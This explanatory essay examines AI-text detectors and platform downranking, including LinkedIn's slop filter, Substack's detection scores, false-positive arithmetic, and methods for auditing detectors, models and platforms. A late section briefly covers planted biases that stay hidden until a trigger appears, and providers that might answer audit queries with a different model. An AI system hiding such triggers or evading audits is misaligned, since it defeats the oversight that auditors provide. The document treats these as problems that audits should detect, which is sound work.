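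Cleaning can't undo a change of wording. After a paraphrasing model had reworded the human texts, Binoculars flagged 14% of them and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. Those flags aren't clearly mistakes, since a machine had chosen many of the words, but the writer may not have agreed to the rewriting or known about it. NPR describes writers who say they were falsely flagged and wonder what triggered the result. Someone whose text had picked up invisible characters would be even less likely to find the cause, because the text would look exactly as they wrote it.

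Shill and Nandi did not target any group or test a commercial detector. Altering texts also does not train a detector to flag a group's style, so an attacker would have to choose the victims and get access to each of their texts. That is practical for an editor or a publishing tool but not for a stranger.

### Short texts

A detector can also wrongly flag many short human texts without any tampering. At the threshold that flagged about 1% of full-length human texts, the trained classifier RADAR flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words. It also caught 74% of AI texts at that length, up from 24% at full length, so a tester who looked only at the catch rate would think it had improved. RADAR's errors on short texts may explain much of its very high false positive rate on Reddit comments.

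Other detectors did better on short texts. Binoculars was stable at all lengths. Fast-DetectGPT still flagged only 1% of the 50-word human texts, though the share of AI texts it caught fell from 72% to 32%. Among commercial products, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's accuracy largely held up below 50 words, while the other products' results varied more with the kind of text.

A platform that tested RADAR on essays and then ran it on comments would mostly penalise people who write briefly. That would normally be carelessness. But an operator who knew about the problem could use such a detector on one forum and a better one on the rest, and outsiders would have trouble telling this from an honest mistake.

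## Do platforms already show people less of the writing that sounds like AI?

LinkedIn does. In May 2026 it announced that it would limit the reach of posts that its software judges to be generic, AI-generated text. It hasn't published a false positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how often it limits posts by mistake. Substack shows readers a detector's score on request but says the score doesn't affect which posts people see. Other platforms have been less clear about how they treat text. Some writers are already changing their style to avoid suspicion.

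### LinkedIn's policy

Laura Lorenzetti, LinkedIn's executive editor, announced the policy in a blog post. According to Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore*, the author's connections and followers can still see the affected posts, but LinkedIn stops recommending them to anyone else. "Slop" is the common term for low-quality AI content. In an interview for Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*, Lorenzetti said that people were posting 14% more than a year earlier and that the feed had become more competitive.

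How much of their audience a writer loses depends on how many followers they already have. An executive with 100,000 followers can still reach all of them, but a newcomer with 50 connections depends on recommendations to find readers and could lose nearly their whole audience under the same penalty.

To build the system, LinkedIn had editors and content managers label thousands of posts as generic or original, usually with several people judging each post, and then trained classifiers on those labels. The team is mostly former journalists and social media experts, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *LinkedIn Fights AI Slop, Now 40% of Its Long-Form Posts* (2026).

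Sam Corrao Clannon, who leads LinkedIn's products for creators, defined slop to Social Media Today as content that is "potentially sophisticated or polished in its presentation, but lacks substance". LinkedIn's system is therefore not quite an AI-text detector. A thoughtful post drafted with AI should pass, and LinkedIn could downrank an empty post that a person wrote entirely themselves without counting it as a mistake. The standard is the taste of the people who labelled the posts, and people in some professions or cultures may write in a way that those labellers find generic.

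Style still matters, because LinkedIn named the phrasing "it's not X, it's Y" as an obvious sign of AI, and people used that construction long before language models did. *Slanguage* (2026), a newspaper column, calls negation a powerful literary device when used thoughtfully, but complains that lines such as "This isn't a job, it's a calling" now saturate LinkedIn. TechRadar also listed the "em dash problem" as a sign, but other accounts of Lorenzetti's post mention only the phrasing.

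LinkedIn said that in early tests its system correctly identified generic content 94% of the time. The Next Web pointed out that the company had shared no data on false positives, and The Decoder's *LinkedIn's war on AI slop is not just a policy update* added that outsiders can't verify any of its figures. The 94% could mean that the system caught 94% of the generic posts, or that 94% of the posts it flagged were generic. If it means the first, it doesn't measure wrong flags, since a system that flagged every post would catch 100% of the generic ones. If it means the second, 6% of the flags in the test were wrong, but the share of wrong flags on a real feed could be very different.

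On 30 July, LinkedIn added a button that lets members report a post because it "seems like AI slop". In August, its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, announced that more than a million people had used the button in its first two weeks. He also said that members' views of what LinkedIn classifies as slop had fallen by 40% from a few weeks earlier (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*).

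The 40% figure suggests that downranking reduces views, but it can't show that LinkedIn downranks the right posts. LinkedIn counted views of whatever its own classifiers label as slop, so if they mislabel a good post, any views it loses make the downranking look more successful.

LinkedIn hasn't said whether the amount of AI-generated content on the platform is falling, according to TechSpot. Outside estimates don't show a fall. Pangram reported in July that about 41% of long LinkedIn posts were fully AI-generated. *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in December, GPTZero put the share at about 20% for social media as a whole and twice that for LinkedIn. The two companies' figures can't establish a trend because they used different detectors and samples.

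LinkedIn has continued to extend the policy. In October, Tim Junka, an engineering executive, described how the company approaches detection and trains its AI agents (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn exec offers insight into the battle against AI slop*). In November, the company took a further step against AI-generated comments (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments*). Its classifiers for comments use posting speed and frequency as well as wording, which probably makes them less likely to penalise a person for style alone.

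Dan Roth, LinkedIn's editor-in-chief, told CNN that a team acts as "content therapists" for executives, subject experts and other users who ask why a post they had run through an AI model performed poorly. LinkedIn has more than 1.3 billion registered users, so most people whose posts lose reach will never get this help.

### Who can use the button, and against whom?

LinkedIn has described the effect of reporting a post in two ways. A spokesperson said that reported posts get less reach, much like posts marked "not interested" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *What happens if your LinkedIn post gets tagged as AI slop*). Corrao Clannon later described the button as a way for members to control their own feeds. A post's wider reach falls only if many people report it, according to Social Media Today. The two accounts are compatible if marking a post "not interested" mainly affects the feed of the person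 who marks it.

LinkedIn also uses reports to tune its classifiers, as Srinivasan said when he launched the button, and this indirect effect may matter more. If enough people report posts in a certain style, the classifiers could learn to treat that style as slop and limit posts that nobody has reported. Outsiders could then influence a platform's training data, which is otherwise hard to do with a well-run detector.

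Waldemar Ingdahl of the Institute for Futures Studies raised the danger of misuse with Srinivasan. He argued that people need to trust that reports reflect a post's quality, rather than its popularity, disagreement with it or a coordinated campaign. For example, a political group could agree to report everything its opponents post. Srinivasan said that LinkedIn combines many signals and has built safeguards against unfair targeting. But the company has been "cagey" about how it uses the reports, according to Engadget's *LinkedIn says its AI slop button is working*.

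Whether a campaign could work depends on how concentrated it is. A thousand people acting together would be only 0.1% of the million who used the button in its first two weeks, so they could hardly change what the classifiers treat as slop in general. But if they all reported posts from one small community, they could account for nearly all the reports about it. Ingdahl described a risk and didn't cite a case of it happening.

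Honest reports could be unfair too, because people who click the button can usually judge only by style and what they assume about the writer. Tech Trenches, a newsletter, describes an experiment in which Haoran Chu and colleagues showed made-up college applications to 644 people in the United States. Participants were more likely to think international students had used AI, especially when the writing had features that sound machine-made. They also rated applicants they thought had used AI as less competent, sociable and moral. The experiment didn't involve LinkedIn, but LinkedIn members could easily make the same assumptions. Fewer than one in a thousand registered users used the button in the first two weeks, and those who did probably dislike AI writing more than most.

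LinkedIn now tells authors privately, on their analytics page, when other members have reported a post as slop. According to Storytelling Edge, Srinivasan said that "AI and slop are not the same thing" and that people who refine their thoughts with AI would want to know when they sound inauthentic. As he described it, the notice covers what other members think of a post, so authors would not learn from it that a classifier had limited the post's reach.

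### The owner also supplies the writing tools

Microsoft owns LinkedIn, so a member could accept Microsoft's help with a post and then lose readers on the company's own platform because the post sounds like AI. Microsoft has also invested heavily in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Within months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, LinkedIn introduced its own AI features, including personalised writing suggestions, according to Fortune (2024). In 2024 it added "Enhance your post", which turned a member's idea into a polished draft. Days before the May announcement, Microsoft promoted a new Copilot writing feature by demonstrating it on LinkedIn with what The Decoder called a "maximally generic post".

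This looks more like inconsistency than a plan to harm anyone. When LinkedIn introduced the button, it also replaced its drafting tool, "Enhance your post", with one that proofreads without changing the writer's voice (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). As LinkedIn's chief executive, Ryan Roslansky told Bloomberg that members used the writing suggestions less than he had expected, probably because sounding machine-made could hurt their professional reputation (summarised in Digital Watch, *LinkedIn users still hesitate to use AI writing tools*).

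A company in this position could still favour its own products. Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in July 2026, but exempted videos that people had edited or enhanced with Snapchat's own AI tools. That may be a reasonable way to separate editing from generating, but if a text platform made a similar exception, people who used its own assistant could keep their reach while those who used a rival's lost it. There is no evidence that LinkedIn does this.

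### Substack shows a score instead

Substack, a newsletter platform, licensed Pangram's detector and introduced it on 21 July 2026. Any reader can request a scan of a post, note, comment or reply and get a percentage. The text must be longer than 100 words and published since the launch. A spokesperson said that the tools "do not impact discovery on the platform", according to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a 'Witch Hunt'*.

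Authors can test drafts before publishing, switch off detection for a post, and report and remove scans they consider mistaken. They can also add a "How I make this" statement explaining whether and how they use AI. Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes a newsletter about AI, told 404 Media that he liked these statements but worried that the scores would wrongly flag non-native and neurodivergent writers and make readers suspicious from the start.

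Substack's tool doesn't directly take readers away from writers, as LinkedIn's filter does, but it could damage their credibility because readers see the score next to their work. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter, said that one false accusation could do almost irreversible damage to a writer's reputation. Switching off detection still leaves some risk, because readers see a notice that detection is unavailable and may assume that the writer has something to hide. Substack's policy could also change. According to Tech Trenches, Substack's announcement lists ranking among the things it is considering for later.

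Readers may also misunderstand the percentage. When Substack launched the feature, Pangram 3.3 classified each segment of about 150 to 350 words as a single unit. If a model had written 50 words of a 200-word text, the detector could label the whole text as AI, so a score of 54% didn't mean that a model had written 54% of the words. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, called this "not ideal" and said the company was working on a change. Pangram has since released newer versions.

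Pangram rated a 5,000-word essay by the essayist Freddie deBoer entirely human, but rated 300 words from it entirely AI when he scanned them separately, according to Tech Trenches. Pangram's estimate of one false positive in 10,000 texts may therefore be too optimistic for Substack's short notes. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel found no false positives when they ran Pangram on 40 academic papers by people writing in English as a second language. But each paper had at least 4,000 words, and 40 papers are too few to rule out an error rate of several percent.

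### Other platforms and editors

Most large social media platforms rely mainly on automated labels to deal with AI-generated posts, and the labels miss some AI work and mislabel some human work, as Shibu notes in Entrepreneur. Many of the platforms' rules concern video, images or music. YouTube, Pinterest and Spotify have tried to limit spammy AI content, according to a CNN report that Egypt Independent reprinted as *Even LinkedIn is getting tired of your AI-written posts* (2026). None of this shows that platforms downrank text for its style.

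Reddit deletes AI-generated posts and bans accounts that spam, and many of its volunteer moderators strongly oppose AI writing, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. People whose posts are deleted can at least find out that they are gone. X did not respond to 404 Media's questions, and it is unclear whether its ranking takes AI-like style into account. Medium's 2024 rules kept AI-generated stories out of its general recommendations and its programme for paid stories.

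Since March 2024, Google Search's spam policies have targeted pages mass-produced mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software wrote them. The journalist Chris Morris mentions a study in which AI-generated stories did worse than others in search engines. Those stories could easily have done worse because they had little to offer or appeared on new websites that few other sites link to, so the study doesn't show that Google penalises a style.

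Editors can do more harm with a false flag than a feed can, because they often make a single decision about a whole piece. Tech Trenches reports that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, ran detectors and rejected offending submissions without a full review. Pangram had found that about 21% of the conference's peer reviews were fully machine-generated.

People can also make this mistake without software. Tech Trenches describes building a text generator for a client who dismissed every result as machine-made slop. The team eventually sent over one of the client's own articles, which the client's staff had written before the project began, and got the same response. Tech Trenches acknowledges that this is one client and one article, but it suggests that readers who expect AI writing can easily mistake human writing for it.

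### The case for downranking

The best argument for downranking is the amount of machine-written text. Pangram analysed roughly a million posts that users of its browser extension saw over two months. It flagged about 41% of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words as fully AI-generated, compared with roughly a third of long posts on X and a tenth on Reddit and Substack. *As social networks fill up with AI slop* quotes a passage that gives the share across all five platforms as 13.8% of all posts and about a quarter of long ones.

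Pangram sells detectors, so it benefits from concern about AI text. The people who install its extension also aren't typical readers. Spero thinks the true share is higher because these people are more likely to block accounts that post AI text. Even if the share were half as large, a reader would see many such posts every day.

Spero calls AI content "a tax on readers' time". Someone can generate a long post in a minute, and a thousand readers may then each spend a minute finding that it has nothing to offer. Generic posts also hurt human writers by taking up limited space in the feed. LinkedIn has a commercial reason to act as well, because it fears that readers who see too many AI posts will leave. Roth told CNN that these posts all start to sound the same.

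PYMNTS's *LinkedIn's Feed Is 41% Fake and the Cleanup Starts Now* argues that a flawed detector is better than none because platforms depend on readers' attention and trust, which decline when people can't tell a human voice from mass-produced text. Digg, a link-sharing site, shut down its app in March 2026 after automated accounts overwhelmed it. Digg's problem was spam and fake accounts more than prose style, but the shutdown shows what a platform can lose by doing too little.

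Some evidence also suggests that readers are less interested in these posts. *How generative AI has changed LinkedIn publishing* (Conscious Enterprise Network, 2025) describes a study by Originality.ai of 8,795 LinkedIn posts. Those that its detector classed as likely AI received 45% fewer likes and comments than the others. The data end in October 2024, so the policy of May 2026 can't explain the gap. But the gap may exist because people with few followers are more likely to use AI. The result also can't show whether readers object to AI or to bland writing, whoever produces it.

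The case for downranking posts that waste readers' time is therefore stronger than the case for downranking a style, because some people who write in that style have something to say.

### How often would a flag be wrong?

LinkedIn's figures don't allow anyone to calculate how many writers it wrongly downranks, but an example with assumed numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a system catches 94% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 6% of human ones. LinkedIn has not published that 6%, and the example simplifies its policy by treating every AI-written post as one that the system should flag. With p for the share of posts that are AI-written, c for the share of those that the system catches and f for the false positive rate:

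Share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp]

The table applies this to 1,000 long posts. The first row uses Pangram's figure for LinkedIn, and the others describe a community where people use AI much less.

| Posts that are AI-written | False positive rate | AI posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 6% | 385 | 35 | 8% |
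| 10% | 6% | 94 | 54 | 36% |
| 10% | 12% | 94 | 108 | 53% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 94 | 0.09 | 0.1% |

In the first two rows, a person who writes without AI faces the same risk of being flagged, 6 in 100 for each post, but the share of flags that are right differs. About 92% are right across LinkedIn as a whole, while more than a third are wrong in the second community. Someone who relied on the LinkedIn figure would trust flags in that community far too much. Flags would then be least reliable for the people who use AI least.

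The third row assumes that this community's style also resembles a model's, so the system wrongly flags its human posts twice as often. Most flags are then wrong. The last row uses the error rate Pangram claims for its detector, and the problem nearly disappears. For a platform, the false positive rate on its users' posts therefore matters much more than a figure like 94%.

Under the same assumptions, human writers could gain from downranking if the system divides a fixed number of views equally among the posts it recommends and gives flagged posts none. In the first row, about 579 of the 1,000 posts remain, so each gets 1.73 times as many views as before. Human posts get about 62% more views overall, even though 35 of them lose all their views. A small group of writers would still gain on average unless the system wrongly flagged more than 42% of their posts. In the community where only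 10% of posts are AI-written and the general false positive rate is 6%, that limit falls to about 15%.

An average gain would not console the people whose posts the system keeps flagging while others in their group gain readers.

### How writers respond

Some writers change how they write to avoid being flagged. Jacobs, in *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans*, describes a student whose school laptop came with a detector. The detector scored an essay on a Kurt Vonnegut story as 18% AI-written, and the score fell to zero when the student replaced "devoid" with "without". Another student, who had always written her own work, started running drafts through AI tools to see whether a detector would flag them. A third spent hours rephrasing original sentences.

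Substack writer Ida-Emilia Kaukonen ran her own prose through an unnamed detector, which scored it 79% AI. When she added model-written text, the score fell to 54%. She had already given up em dashes and said she was uncomfortable with having to damage her voice further to avoid looking like a machine.

Individual stories like these can't show how common such changes are, but the word "delve" offers some broader evidence. *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam (Mezeklieva, 2026), reports that the word's use in major scholarly databases rose by more than 1,500% between 2022 and 2024. Use of the word then fell after people identified it as a sign of ChatGPT. The word "significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which attracted less attention, continued to rise. If people had stopped using models, both words should have become less common. Writers may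 be avoiding "delve" in their own prose or deleting it from a model's, and developers may have trained newer models to use it less.

In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li looked for a wider change in messages on the chat platform Discord and in computer science papers from 2021 to 2024. They compared how well two models predicted each text. One was trained only on writing from before 2022, and the other was the newer Llama 3. A text counted as more AI-like if Llama 3 predicted it much better than the older model did. By mid-2023 this measure had risen by 23% on Discord and by 15% in the papers. It later fell to 18% and 12% below those peaks, which would put both almost back where they started.

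Doshi and Li attribute the fall to writers avoiding habits that had become associated with AI. The timing fits, but their study is observational, and the fall may have a simpler cause. The training data for the version of Llama 3 they used ended in March 2023, so later writing may have been harder for it to predict just because it was new.

Writers also didn't all change in the same direction. Doshi and Li classed 18% of 2,100 Discord users as having moved towards the newer style and 21% as having avoided it. Another 41% changed their style moderately while writing more about AI, and the rest fitted none of these groups.

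Mezeklieva tested the response more directly in an experiment. Participants edited a news article to make it sound more human, and each edited version went to the next person in a chain. Each version had to differ from the output of a simulated language model that had supposedly learned from the previous edits. By their own judgement, participants found further changes to make in every round. As the chains went on, the vocabulary became steadily less varied, but sentence complexity did not change consistently.

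A detector that relies on predictability could be more likely to flag writers who drop unusual words to seem human. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify the wording of American students' essays, detectors from 2023 flagged more of them. Mezeklieva didn't run the edited articles through detectors or ask other readers to judge them, so it is unclear whether the participants' changes would have fooled either.

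The usual advice has a similar weakness. O'Sullivan recommends that LinkedIn members avoid em dashes, neat bullet points and phrases such as "let's dive in". This may well help with readers deciding whether to click the slop button, but it probably does little against a detector like Pangram's, which, according to Tech Trenches, treats an em dash as one of hundreds of thousands of signals.

Adapting is harder for some people than for others. Dadland Maye, a writing instructor, reports that the pressure is greatest at colleges such as the City University of New York. Many students there speak several languages, face different AI rules in each course and work 20 to 40 hours a week, which leaves them less time to rewrite sentences that were already fine. One student told Maye, "I revise and revise. It takes too much time."

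Sounding less polished can itself hurt people who write in a second or third language. Tech Trenches is written by someone whose third language is English, and who has used Grammarly since 2021 and would not publish without it. Its corrections counted as ordinary editing then, but may now get a text labelled "AI-assisted". The writer's team in Ukraine also writes smooth, direct English without filler, a style readers increasingly take for a machine's. These writers could leave in some mistakes to seem human, but a client or employer might then doubt their English.

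New writers may face a similar problem. Karen Spinner analysed about 16,800 Substack posts for one construction that models overuse, and found that newsletters started after late 2022 used it more than twice as often as older ones. Nobody can tell how many of those sentences were written by models and how many by people who had picked up the habit from reading. A filter that penalised the construction would affect newer newsletters most, and they usually have the fewest subscribers to fall back on.

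## How could an outsider tell that a style is being suppressed?

An outsider can measure fairly well whether a detector flags one group's writing more often. Showing that a platform limits the group's reach is much harder, and an outsider can rarely prove that the limit was intentional. Two of the best-known findings about hidden ranking, a leak from TikTok and an experiment Twitter ran on its own users, came from inside the companies.

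### What came from inside TikTok and Twitter

In December 2019, the German news site netzpolitik.org published Köver and Reuter's *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*, which described leaked moderation rules. TikTok told its moderators to mark videos by people with disabilities, including autism and Down syndrome, as "Risk 4", which made them visible only in the country where they were uploaded. For someone in Germany, that cut the potential audience from about a billion people to 5.5 million. TikTok gave users it considered especially vulnerable a further mark, "Auto R", when their videos came up for review at 6,000 to 10,000 views. Those videos dropped out of the main recommendation feed after a set number of views.

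TikTok also kept a list of 24 accounts that got this mark whatever they posted. One belonged to Annika, a 21-year-old who posted dance videos and described herself as a confident fat woman. She learned about the list from the journalists. Two of her videos had gone viral about a year earlier and she had more than 22,000 followers, so her account looked successful from outside. A cap that starts at several thousand views is very hard to notice, and a researcher's test account with a small audience would never reach it.

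In March 2020, The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* reported on further rules, which required moderators to keep videos out of the main feed if, for example, the user had "too many wrinkles" or a cracked wall at home. A TikTok spokesperson called this an early, blunt attempt to prevent bullying. But the documents didn't mention bullying and said that such videos could put off new users. The rules that Köver and Reuter had seen did refer to cyberbullying, so TikTok may have had different reasons for different rules, and nobody could have worked out either reason from view counts.

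Twitter had a comparison that no outsider could have set up. When the company introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a feed that showed the newest posts first. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, most of whom worked at the company, compared these users with a sample of those on the personalised feed:

Amplification = (share of personalised-feed users who saw the posts ÷ share of newest-first users who saw them) − 1

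The study covered 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of them, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. A value of 100% means ranking doubled the audience.

When Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification. This result can be consistent with their party-level result because politicians' audiences overlap. A party gains more if ranking shows each of its members to different new readers than if it shows them all to the same ones. An audit of writing style would also have to choose between measuring a group's combined reach and measuring the effect on each writer.

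The study didn't determine what caused the party gap, but it could measure the effect of ranking because Twitter knew how many people saw the same posts without ranking. Public view counts don't include that number.

### Testing the detector

The detector is the easiest part of the chain to test, because anyone with access can run texts through it. An auditor collects human writing from each group, matches the samples for topic, length and kind of text, and compares the detector's false positive rates at the same threshold.

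To measure how often a detector wrongly flags a style, an outsider needs texts known to be written by people. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but 14.9% and 8.9% respectively of those from 2023 to 2025. Nobody can tell how many of the later flags were mistakes, because some writers may have used a model. Older texts avoid this problem, but a group's style may have changed since they were written. Paying people to write under supervision would solve both problems but cost much more.

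The auditor should also decide in advance how large a gap matters. When Park and colleagues compared documents before and after editing, their huge sample made even tiny changes in score statistically significant for most of the 13 detectors, but the changes were large enough to matter in practice for only seven.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of texts. For two groups of equal size, and an auditor who wants to detect any gap at all, it becomes:

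n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₂ − f₁)²

Here n is the number of human texts per group, and f₁ and f₂ are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

| False positive rates to tell apart | Human texts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | about 280 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
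| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | about 235,000 |
| 0.01% and 1% | about 800 |

The 2023 study of TOEFL essays had about 90 texts per group. That was enough to establish a gap between false-positive rates of 61% and 5%, but it would usually miss one between 5% and 1%. The best detectors flag around 1 in 10,000 human texts, so few auditors could collect enough writing to show that one group's rate is double another's. Even if a detector flags none of a group's 10,000 texts, its true rate for that group could be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. Large gaps are much easier to find. If a detector almost never flags most people's writing but flags one group's 1% of the time, 800 texts from each are enough to show the difference.

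Extra texts from the larger group help only a little. Even with an unlimited supply of them, telling 2% from 1% takes about 1,500 texts from the smaller group. These figures assume one text per writer. Further texts from the same writer add less information, because a detector that flags someone once will probably flag them again. If the auditor takes ten texts from each writer and half of the variation in the results is between writers, the sample has to be 5.5 times as large, or about 12,700 texts per group instead of 2,300.

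The results also go out of date. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that detectors can lose accuracy on text from models that were not in their training data. Detector companies therefore have reason to retrain whenever a new model appears, and each retraining can change which human texts a detector flags. An auditor needs to record the detector's version and the test date, then repeat the test later. The repeat needs new texts because running a text through a commercial detector gives the company a copy of it.

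### Testing the model

To audit the model, an outsider would check whether a new version writes more like one group than the old version did. The auditor first has to notice that the model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that providers may alter a model without changing its version name.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheap test for whether a model has changed. The test uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first words are almost exactly tied, so that it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time. The researchers monitored 53 models on commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, only one of which they could match directly to a provider's public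 list of changes. Hourly checks would cost about half a dollar per model per year. The test doesn't identify what changed, and new hardware or software can also trigger it.

The next step is to measure the change in style. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of human texts and compared their continuations with the rest of the originals. They scored both on six dimensions, such as how narrative a text is, and scaled each difference by how much the two halves of a human text differ. An auditor could use the same scale to measure how far each version of a model is from samples of each group's writing. But the prompts should be ordinary requests, because continuing a text shows how well a model can imitate a style, not how it writes by default.

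Measuring only the distance between the model's style and each group's can mislead an auditor. In the earlier bell-curve example, moving the model closer to both groups by the same amount added far more false flags for group B than for group A. A more direct test would be to train the same simple detector twice, once on the output of each version of the model, with the same human texts both times, and then count each group's false flags on human writing that neither detector had seen.

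Large shifts in style also happen without any apparent plan. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) gave the same prompts to models from 2024 and 2026. In texts about health misinformation, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 used contractions such as "don't" twelve times as often as Claude Haiku 3.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini used them only slightly more often than GPT-4o. Most of the newer models also wrote in a more direct, argumentative way. The rise in contractions brings Claude Haiku's style closer to that of people who write informally, but there is no sign that Anthropic wanted to harm them.

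Rudnicka and Juzek also reran an unchanged model from 2023, Mistral 7B, as a check. It used 23% to 25% more contractions than in the original run, perhaps because of chance or different software. An auditor who skipped this check could mistake a difference of that size for a change in the model.

Other shifts may involve features that nobody thought to count. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model list the differences between two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts, then tested these hypotheses on 500 new prompts. They found that a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, a change Google had not documented. The same method could reveal a shift towards one group's writing habits, provided the prompts bring those habits out.

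### Testing the platform

To test a platform, an auditor writes each post in two versions with the same content but different styles. The auditor first asks readers who don't know the purpose of the test to rate both versions, and drops any pair in which they rate one clearly higher, because readers' reactions also affect reach. The auditor then assigns the versions at random to accounts with similar followings, has the accounts swap styles from post to post, and compares how many people each version reaches.

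View counts vary widely from post to post, so the test needs many posts. Suppose about two-thirds of posts get between 22% and 450% of the median number of views. With the same error limits as before and a separate account for each post, the test would need about 75 posts per style to detect a style penalty that halves views, and about 710 per style to detect one that cuts them by 20%.

Average views are a poor measure if a platform leaves most posts alone and severely limits a few, as LinkedIn does. A better measure would be the share of posts that reach no one beyond the author's connections and followers, if the auditor can find this out. Distinguishing a rate of 3% from one of 6% would take about 750 posts per style.

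Many people compare existing view counts instead of running an experiment. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a US survey in which users most often concluded that a platform was secretly limiting them after a drop in views, likes or similar figures. The paper's own study shows how this method can mislead. Ibrahim and Girmay recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour for almost four weeks, producing 556,946 readings. When they treated every reading as independent evidence, TikTok seemed to be suppressing one side, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance appeared to be less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

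But a video's view count at three o'clock is almost the same as at two, so the extra readings added very little information. When Ibrahim and Girmay compared accounts instead, the gap disappeared. They also shuffled the political labels at random among the accounts, which removed any real difference between the sides. They still found a gap 95% of the time with the first method, but only 4% of the time when they compared accounts, which is about the rate expected by chance.

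The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to politics. On Israel and Palestine, the pro-Palestinian accounts were larger and posted mostly in Arabic. Views grow more slowly than followers, so large accounts look suppressed when researchers count views per follower. A comparison of formal and informal writers could easily go wrong in the same way. The study had only 31 accounts for one main topic and 25 for the other, so it could rule out a very large penalty by TikTok but not a moderate one.

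Researchers can also check what readers are shown, using volunteers or test accounts. Because feeds are personalised, two test accounts can receive different posts for reasons unrelated to the writer. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) partly addresses this on TikTok by cloning test accounts, so that several runs start from the same history. Test accounts that follow a fixed script also behave too predictably to stand in for real people, so *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes having AI agents run them. Platforms can also make audits harder by withdrawing access to data. Many earlier audits of YouTube relied on access that it no longer offers, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025).

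A platform could get a much clearer answer by copying Twitter's design. It would exempt a random 1% of readers from its style filter, then compare the share of exempt readers who see each group's posts with the share of other readers who do. The difference would show how much reach each group loses to the filter. Outsiders can't run this experiment, and as Ibrahim and Girmay point out, only the platform's own logs can show whether a post reached fewer people because the platform limited it or because readers weren't interested.

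### Why intent is so hard to prove

A reliable gap between groups does not show what caused it. It would suggest an accident if competing models changed in the same way at the same time, or if the gap disappeared when the texts had the same length. A plan would be more likely if a platform lowered its threshold for one political forum just before an election and restored it afterwards, though the platform might have been reacting to a wave of spam.

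Internal records are better evidence. The TikTok leaks showed that the company had deliberately limited certain people's reach, although its motive remained in dispute. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on altered system prompts because of rogue employees or bad updates. A user who saw only Grok's answers would have had trouble telling sabotage from a mistake.

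A company that wanted to hide a change could also treat auditors differently from other users. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a test of whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. They made the test queries hard to recognise, because a provider that spotted them could answer with a different model. But the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and outsiders don't have one for closed models such as Claude.

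A planted bias that stays hidden until its trigger appears is even harder to find. Kempf and colleagues had a related problem with a model trained to assume its user was a woman. Their methods missed the assumption because it never showed in the answers they collected. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models' internal activity to look for differences nobody has thought to test for. This requires the developer's cooperation if the model is closed.

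It is sometimes easier to establish what a company knew than why it acted. According to Köver and Reuter's source, TikTok staff repeatedly objected to the rules on disabled users, and managers in China dismissed their complaints. An outside auditor can also put a company on notice by sending it the audit results and publishing the date they were sent. If the company then keeps updating its detector for a year without fixing a well-documented gap, it is knowingly accepting the harm, even if the gap began by accident.

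## Which technical and editorial safeguards reduce the harm?

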